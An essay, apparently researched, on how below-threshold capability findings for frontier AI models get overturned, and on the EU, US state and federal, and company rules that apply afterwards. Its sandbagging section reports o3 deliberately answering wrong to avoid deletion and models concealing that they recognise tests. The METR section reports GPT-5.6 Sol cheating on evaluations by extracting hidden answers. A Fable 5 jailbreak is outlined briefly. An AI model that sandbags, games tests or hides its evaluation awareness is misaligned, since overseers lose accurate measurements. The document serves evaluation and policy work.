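The simplest reason for a model to underperform is that its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. To avoid this problem, Anthropic used a version of Claude Mythos Preview without the usual refusals when it checked the biology tests for signs of underperformance, according to *Sandbagging*, a secondary summary of the company's work. Anthropic had another Claude model review 1,000 test transcripts, 597 of them from this version.

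Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a real possibility, but it does not claim that sandbagging has distorted the company's threshold tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company considers two possibilities. People could instruct a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test, or the model could do so by itself, for example because a low score would bring less monitoring. Instructing a model to do badly would require no advance in AI, only a developer with a reason to want a low score.

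Some experimental evidence supports the second route. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 worked out the right answers to a chemistry test and then submitted wrong ones, because it had information that a high score would lead to its deletion. The researchers designed this situation, so the study shows that a model can sandbag but not how often models do.

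A model has to recognise a test before it can treat the test differently, and the evidence that models recognise tests is stronger. In tests by AISI, which Anthropic published in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model. But it said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so evaluators who look for such remarks in the transcripts will miss most cases. Test awareness can also grow during training. In one OpenAI training run, the share of cases with signs of it was 2% in an early version of the model and 20.6% in a late one, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

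So far, test awareness seems to have mostly damaged tests of how a model behaves, rather than tests of what it can do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was that test awareness might have weakened the results, and that similar bad behaviour might remain undetected. Anthropic has found signs of test awareness in some of its audits. It picked its main examples from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

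A model that recognises a capability test does not necessarily do badly on it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw the model reason a great deal about the test environment and cheat to get a higher score. Models can also mistake real systems for tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 recognised that an action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", in Anthropic's words, quoted in a letter from US Rep. Casar's office.

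If a model held back on the first test, that test's finding was wrong. This is difficult to prove later, because a higher score on a second test could also mean that the testers elicited more of the model's ability. The two explanations need different remedies, since a larger token budget helps a model that ran out of tokens but not one that is avoiding a high score.

### Updated models

AISI's work on Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners, shows how an update can make an earlier test result out of date. One of AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. An early version of the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*), and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. AISI concluded that big jumps in ability can happen without a new model release.

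The older version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version in 6 of 10, which is weak evidence by itself that the model improved. If the two versions were equally good, chance would split 9 successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. But AISI also found that the newer version completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that attack before. The update probably did make the model more capable, but the increase from 3 to 6 successes is a poor measure of how much.

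The early result described the early version, so it was not a mistake. Confusion arises when two versions share a name. In August 2026 OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT users while some of its other products still used the July version. OpenAI assessed the August version separately and treated it as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but found it below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A below-threshold finding is clear only if it identifies the exact version the developer tested.

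A newer model's score doesn't correct an older model's score. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The second score is for a different model, so it doesn't show that anyone had underrated GPT-5.

A finding about one AI model can depend on a finding about another. G42, for example, presumes that its own model is below a threshold if it scores lower than a model already found to be below that threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such comparisons as common, so overturning one finding can undermine several others.

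### New tools and surroundings

A model usually works inside a scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and decides what it does next. Riegler and colleagues cite a study that ran the same model in different publicly ranked scaffolds on 89 computing tasks, and its success rate ranged from about 20% to about 80%. A developer that tested the model only in the weakest scaffold would have measured its performance there accurately but greatly underestimated what other people could do with it.

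Whether a better scaffold proves the first finding wrong depends on when the scaffold became available. If it existed at the time of the first test and the testers did not try it, the finding was wrong because of poor elicitation. If someone built it later, the finding was right at the time but no longer holds. An intermediate case is a scaffold that did not yet exist but that a competent tester could have foreseen. A developer can deal with this case only by leaving a margin below the threshold.

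Riegler and colleagues also raise the opposite problem, that testers can credit a model with work the scaffold did. They built a system around a very small model to look for 9 weaknesses planted in a piece of software, and the system found them all. Without the researchers' hand-written parts, the same model found none by the strict measure and 2 by a looser one.

A later test result is easier to dispute when it depends on the tester's scaffold (the tools built around the model). A developer can reply that the result came from the scaffold and that any other model would have done as well with it. Anthropic made a similar argument about the jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals) that reportedly led to the suspension of its Fable 5 model in June 2026. Testers can settle the question by running a weaker model in the same scaffold. If the weaker model does nearly as well, the result is mostly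 due to the scaffold.

### Changed thresholds and scoring rules

A finding can also change because the rating scale changes. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped using its "low" and "medium" risk levels and kept only "high" and "critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A model that had been rated "medium" lost its rating, though its abilities had not changed.

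The best measured examples come from METR, which calls the estimates of task length described above 50% time horizons. In January 2026 METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and retested 14 models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models were the same, so the differences came from the new mix of tasks and, in part, from chance. Most of the new estimates were within the wide margins of error that METR had already given for the old ones.

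In March 2026 METR corrected a real mistake. It calculates time horizons by fitting a curve to each model's results. If *h* is the model's time horizon, the probability that it succeeds on a task of length *t* is

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is exactly one half. The old calculation contained an extra term that made every curve slightly too flat. The most capable models succeed on most of the tasks METR has, so the point where their success falls to one half is near the end of the available data. A flatter curve reaches that point later, which made these models look better than they were. The correction cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR (2026).

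METR's other checks also mostly lowered recent estimates. Before each check below, Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours.

| Check | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that METR had published | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
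| Allowing for errors in the human completion times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

METR ran each check separately, so the reductions can't simply be added together. The estimate is also sensitive to a few odd failures on easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its score. The failures had stretched the original curve, which could drop more steeply without them.

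A time horizon is an estimate that can move up or down, whereas a completed task sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A regulator that planned only for upward revisions would sometimes leave a model under restrictions that a better calculation no longer supported. Rosiglitazone's restrictions similarly outlasted the evidence for them. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough.

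### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule made the largest difference in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden shortcuts. With METR's standard scaffold, Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR could treat the attempts that involved cheating in three ways.

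| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol is about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos under METR's usual scoring rule. Under the most generous rule, Sol is far ahead of both. If a law set a threshold at 100 hours, the same test results could put Sol on either side of it, depending on the scoring rule.

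Each rule has a defect. Counting an attempt that ended in cheating as a failure may understate Sol's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability that the task did not measure, although the ability to find flaws in a computer system is worrying in its own right. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

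METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the general trend in AI progress and other test scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is probably right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own data. OpenAI also had a legal right to block parts of METR's report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

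### Has anyone reversed a published finding?

As of early October 2026, no developer or outside tester appears to have published a below-threshold finding and later publicly reversed it for an unchanged model, though several cases come close.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after new tests of its then-unreleased model Astra, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The tests changed OpenAI's view within days, but it had not previously published a finding that Astra was below the Critical level.

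A week later Anthropic published its August risk report, which kept an existing conclusion but with less confidence. The company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, but its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", according to Benzinga (2026). A saturated test can't register further gains because models already score so highly on it. In the same report Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. That estimate concerns how models behave and how well the company controls them, not a capability that someone retested.

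Precaution is one reason for the lack of reversals. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule that level out. It had done the same for an earlier GPT-5 model in biology and chemistry. A developer that does this has no below-threshold finding to reverse. Anthropic (2025) also acknowledged uncertainty in a pilot report on its Opus 4 model, where one heading about tests of the model's ability to deceive reads "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities".

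The other reasons are less reassuring. Developers replace their models every few months, and testers with limited time have little reason to return to an old one. When METR introduced its new tasks in January 2026, it retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Under the assumptions in the earlier calculation, 50 below-threshold findings would include three or four mistakes, and most of those mistakes could remain undiscovered. Outsiders can't check a finding about a retired model unless its developer has kept a copy and lets them test it.

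## What do AI rules require after a finding is overturned?

In the earlier example, a developer found its model below a capability threshold in January, and a September test put it above. Suppose the threshold concerns help with biological weapons, and the developer released the model in January. Suppose also that the September result was higher only because an outside tester got better performance from the unchanged model, and that nobody has been hurt.

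No US federal law covers what happens when a finding about an AI model is overturned. The main state laws hold developers to policies they write themselves. The European Union comes closer, with a code of practice whose signatories promise to reopen an assessment when better tests undermine it. Two American proposals would create a formal federal procedure, but neither was law at the start of December 2026. When the US government wanted to stop a model in June 2026, it used export law.

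| Rules | Who can reopen the question | On what evidence | What applies meanwhile | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: system its provider classed as not high-risk | A national regulator | Sufficient reason to doubt the classification, then an evaluation | The system normally stays on sale | A hearing, then the courts |
| EU: general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | The European Commission, or the provider of a designated model after six months | Computing power, test scores, number of users; the provider needs new reasons | The current status | Written arguments, a request for reassessment, EU courts |
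| EU: Commission evaluation of a model | The Commission's AI Office | Its own tests and the provider's documents | The model stays available until the Commission requests a measure | Talks with the Commission, EU courts |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The developer | Reasonable grounds to think its case for release no longer holds | The developer's own safeguards | Not needed, since the developer decides |
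| California and New York laws | The developer | Whatever its published policy specifies | Whatever its published policy specifies | In court, if the state sues |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department | A national security concern, with no published test | A licence requirement, at once | Negotiation, with little scope for a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): verifier's report | A licensed verifier; a Commerce official can order a new assessment | New information, new abilities or changes to the model | The model stays available while the developer responds | A written response |
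| FRONTIER Act (bill): emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | The restriction, at once | A hearing, then a federal court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | The model stays available until the judge acts | In court, before any suspension |
| Company policies | The company | Mainly a new or changed model, or a scheduled review | Whatever the company decides | Not needed, since the company decides |

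### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by their use. A system is potentially high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, can still conclude that it isn't, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task.

Under Article 80 of the EU AI Act, a national regulator must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to doubt the provider's claim that the system is not high-risk. If the regulator finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the rules by a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the regulator can restrict, withdraw or recall the system. The Act also provides for fines if a provider misclassified its system to avoid the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time faces less risk of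 a fine. The duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 80 has little practical effect yet.

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are classified separately, mostly by scale. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

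Under Article 52, the provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only after six months and with new, detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses to change the status, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can move a model into the stricter category without a waiting period.

The January model would almost certainly be in the stricter category from the start, since the leading models easily exceed the computing limit. The September result would therefore not change its legal status. But it could lead the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to run its own evaluation under Article 92. The Commission can demand access to the model for this and appoint outside experts.

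If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also hold talks with the provider first and make its promises legally binding instead of requesting measures.

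The code of practice for general-purpose models fits the September result better than the Act itself does. Signatories write a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable, and they promise to update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include new tools for the model, more computing power during use, and advances in testing that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. Better elicitation is therefore a reason to reopen a finding even if the model has not changed. For their most capable models, signatories generally must also provide an updated report every six months.

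However, the developer decides whether its own explanation has failed, so a company that doesn't want to reopen a finding can argue that a new test proves little. This is harder to do in Europe than elsewhere because the AI Office can read the reports and run its own tests.

### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report with the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. The September result triggers neither duty, because the January model is not new or modified. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a test score that nobody has exploited does not count as an incident.

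The law can still affect the January model in two ways. If the developer promises in its policy to retest released models, failing to do so is a violation, so a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The January report was honest, and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but a developer that kept repeating the January finding after seeing the September result would have a much weaker defence.

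New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. The main difference in incident reporting is that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois also has a frontier-safety law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists all three state laws as ones the bill is meant to override.

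### Company policies

Because the state laws enforce what companies have promised, the details of those promises matter.

OpenAI's framework requires an assessment for each significantly more capable model and whenever the company changes how people can use an existing one, for example by letting customers fine-tune it or by publishing its parameters. It does not list a better test of an unchanged model as a reason for a new assessment.

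OpenAI re-rates updated versions of its models. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the updated Sol the same ratings as the July version. Sol scored above OpenAI's warning level on three of four biology tests for the High threshold and on neither of two tests for Critical. The introduction describes the capability tests as an upper bound because OpenAI ran the model at its highest reasoning setting, but the results section more accurately calls them a lower bound.

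The version of Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026 was more specific. It required a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had built up. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, Anthropic would first take interim measures, such as blocking answers on the dangerous subject or sending those questions to a weaker model. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model. The current version depends more on regular risk reports, such as the one from August 2026.

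Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert level below each danger threshold, so that a warning should come before a model could reach the threshold between two rounds of tests. The company can test more often if progress speeds up. This margin is a sensible way to allow for improvements in elicitation, as long as it is larger than the elicitation gap.

At all three companies, the company's own leaders make the final decision on a rating. An outside tester can publish a result and hope they respond.

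### The change to GPT-5's rating

A company can also lower a rating after release. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a 2026 Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after release, yet OpenAI lowered the risk rating that autumn. Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons, and some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow.

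When OpenAI released GPT-5, it described the High safeguards in biology as a precaution, so a later reduction could simply mean that the company had gathered more evidence and decided the precaution was unnecessary. Executives also reportedly told employees that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. That concern is legitimate, but it is about the drawbacks of safeguards and has no bearing on what the model can do.

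The harmful answers don't settle the question either. They show that the refusals failed, but a guide that a student can follow may contain only textbook information, which would not be enough for OpenAI's High level. The Decoder also doesn't specify which rating changed, and OpenAI's published ratings for later models, including GPT-5.6, are still High in biology and chemistry.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the evidence for the change. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the change was justified or just convenient. OpenAI suspended the users' accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, and no law required it to.

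### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and kept Mythos 5, a version without the same safeguards, for trusted organisations. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

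Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular transfers. The department can send one without first writing a general regulation. It based the letter on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on an existing export regulation.

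American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as to customers abroad. Anthropic had no way to separate citizens from other users, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours of the order.

The evidence is harder to assess because only Anthropic has described it in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says the letter gave no specifics. Anthropic understood from conversations that someone had found a jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without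 any bypass.

The government's case was apparently stronger than this suggests. The Center for AI Safety reports that Amazon found the jailbreak, which let Fable search for vulnerabilities that its safeguards were supposed to put off limits. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency shared Amazon's concerns. But the government has not published a technical assessment, so outsiders cannot compare the two accounts.

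Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Outside groups and internal teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This is a good argument against recalling a model over every jailbreak, but it doesn't show that this one was harmless.

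The department relaxed the order in two steps. In late June, it let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5 after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). DW reports that a small group of American cybersecurity firms regained access. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

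In exchange, Anthropic had to agree to look for and fix security risks in the models, cooperate with the government on future releases, and tell it about malicious activity. The company also built a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, which is the only one of these measures that clearly answers the original complaint. The others give the government a continuing role in the company's releases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

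The order had effects well beyond Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners, also at the government's request, and said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns developers and their customers that they may need controls to check users' nationality.

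The trigger in the Fable case was a bypassed safeguard, not an overturned capability finding. Anthropic had never claimed that Fable was weak at cyberattacks, and had added the safeguards because it thought the underlying model was dangerous without them. Safeguards and capability findings can fail independently. Fable is still the best available evidence of how the US government might act if it became alarmed in September about the January model. It could act within days, on evidence that it never published, under a law that exempts most decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies.

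### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July, would replace this kind of improvisation with a written procedure. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties would apply only to the handful of companies that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

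Under the bill, each developer sets its own capability thresholds. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Commerce official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The verifier judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and reports at least every six months. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute in one of several stated ways, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

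The bill deals directly with a finding that stops being true. If new information, new abilities or changes to the model lead the verifier to conclude that an earlier favourable finding "is no longer valid", it must act on this schedule:

1. Within 7 days, it reports to the Under Secretary and the developer, and assesses whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe.
2. Within 7 days of receiving the report, the developer describes what it will do.
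3. Within another 7 days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 21 days of receiving the report, the developer sends its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary.

The government would have the developer's answer within 28 days of the verifier's conclusion. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one. For the January model, this would improve on current law because a model could be reassessed even if it had not changed.

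However, the September result would count only if the verifier concluded that the developer's safeguards were no longer adequate for a model with the newly discovered ability. If the developer had already protected the model as though it were above the threshold, the favourable finding could stand. The bill also sets no deadline for the verifier to reach a conclusion after seeing new evidence.

The verifier has mixed incentives. The developer hires it, so a strict verifier may lose business, although the bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest. But a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it shows that it identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. A verifier that suspects a mistake therefore has a strong reason to report it.

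The bill requires developers to publish the regular assessment reports within 30 days, with some redactions, but it does not require them to publish the special reports on overturned findings. State attorneys general who sign up would see the special reports. Everyone else might not learn that a finding was overturned until the next regular report, which could be months later.

The government's powers are also limited. A developer that misses one of the deadlines faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not itself require developers to adopt the verifier's recommendations, and it leaves later regulations to define when corrective action is required. The emergency power applies only when a catastrophic risk is already "present or impending". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps earlier. This would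 matter for the January model, because a newly discovered ability can be dangerous long before anyone can show that a catastrophe is imminent.

### How an emergency order would work

If the Secretary of Commerce preliminarily determines that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can issue a provisional order restricting its development, release or internal use. The developer normally receives notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

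The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it. A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. If the developer asks for a hearing on day *a*, the latest possible end date is

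min(45, *a* + 37).

A developer that applies on the first day would face the provisional order for at most 38 days, while one that waits until day 8 or later could face it for the full 45. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order. That order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it.

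The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order normally stays in force during the case. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the developer might never get a court ruling on any other grounds.

The Fable restriction lasted 18 days, short enough to fit within one provisional order. The bill would have given Anthropic a right to see the government's evidence, but a hearing decision could have come later than the settlement Anthropic reached. The jailbreak also probably would not have qualified, because by Anthropic's account the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, far short of a $1 billion cyberattack.

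The bill might not have prevented the June order, however. It makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model for presenting an "imminent catastrophic risk". An official who cited a general national security concern, as the Commerce Department did in June, could argue that this rule did not apply. The sponsors would need to close that gap if they want to stop future governments from using export controls in the same way.

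Violating an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It usually wouldn't apply to someone unconnected to the developer who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

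### Anthropic's draft

Four months after the Fable order, Anthropic began showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Politico reported this on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

The draft sets the same level of harm as the FRONTIER Act, but it covers only dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that commit crimes such as extortion without human oversight.

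The larger difference is that the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself under the draft, even after concluding that the danger was imminent. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Registered evaluators would assess developers periodically and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

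Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from a repeat of June, when Anthropic learned of the order on the day it took effect and, by its own account, had received only verbal evidence from the government. But a dangerous model would stay available until the department had prepared a case and persuaded the court. That could be quick, since American judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases. However, the judge would have to rule on technical evidence about a model's abilities, and both sides could call experts. The requirement would work best in obvious emergencies. For the January model, with a disputed test result and no incident, the department would probably lose or not bring a case.

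Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft AI safety bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so the override is consistent with that position only if the draft is strong enough. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

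### After the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and to the Science Committee for the parts within its jurisdiction (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said Congress could combine the bill with others for a floor vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

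In November, Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

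The reworked bill would also override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The original would stop states from adding any new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Under the new version, California could still pass a law requiring developers to retest released models and publish the results.

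## Which FDA lessons carry over to AI, and which fail?

A law requiring developers to retest released models would still need rules for what to do when a retest contradicts the first result. FDA practice suggests six such rules. All of them can work, with changes, for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Most do much less for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and no regulator can recall the copies.

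### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

The published debate is mostly about approval before release. According to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" for AI: Is It a Workable Idea?*, Geoffrey Hinton says that convincing the FDA that a drug is safe costs about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least comparable demands. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told a G20 session that an "FDA for AI" would be "a disaster for us in the US". His main reason, according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20*, is that new drugs can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. Sacks was more open to disclosure rules and audits, which a system for correcting wrong findings would also need.

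Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, makes a detailed case for approval, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. A company would need permission to train a model above a large computing threshold. It would then agree a list of safety requirements with the regulator and show by experiment that the model met each one. Salvador argues that few models would exceed the threshold and that developers know far more about their models than governments do. He also argues that the regulator needs the power to recall models, because new behaviour can appear after release. He concedes several serious obstacles, including that nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements and that a company could secretly use an uncertified model internally.

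The AI Now Institute puts more weight on information. In its account, the FDA made a secretive industry run studies and document them, then analyzed the data itself and sometimes challenged the companies' conclusions.

The main scholarly doubts concern what drug regulators can take for granted. In a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) observes that they can identify the product and its maker, see the trials and their results, and know most of what can go wrong and estimate how often it will. In a later paper, Carpenter and Ezell identify four ways frontier AI fits approval regulation badly: the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks may spread from one person to another, and many separate actors build and use a model. Carpenter doesn't rule out approval, though, and suggests that governments could start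 with lighter rules, such as a register of models, and learn from them.

These doubts apply most strongly to requiring a licence before release. The six rules are less demanding, because a regulator could apply them to developers' own findings.

### 1. Treat a below-threshold finding as provisional

Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts incomplete evidence on condition that a later trial completes it. This approach suits AI models even better than drugs, because a model's elicitation gap tends to widen after release. A retest on a fixed date also happens even if no one suspects a problem.

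A deadline for further studies needs a consequence for missing it. Carpenter cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies (31%). Another study he cites found that, for approvals from 2013 to 2016, more than seven in ten of these commitments and reports were late by the end of 2020.

Salvador would require periodic tests after release but no regular renewal of the certificate, given how quickly AI capabilities advance. Omitting renewal is reasonable for a model that its developer will retire within three months, although an expiry date would hardly affect that developer. It makes less sense for older models that stay in use for years.

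A more serious objection is that a developer could repeat the same weak test and get the same reassuring answer. The lesson still carries over if the follow-up uses the best public tools available at the time and a larger computing budget than before, as it should. The retest should come after a few months, or sooner if there is a major update or a big advance in tools.

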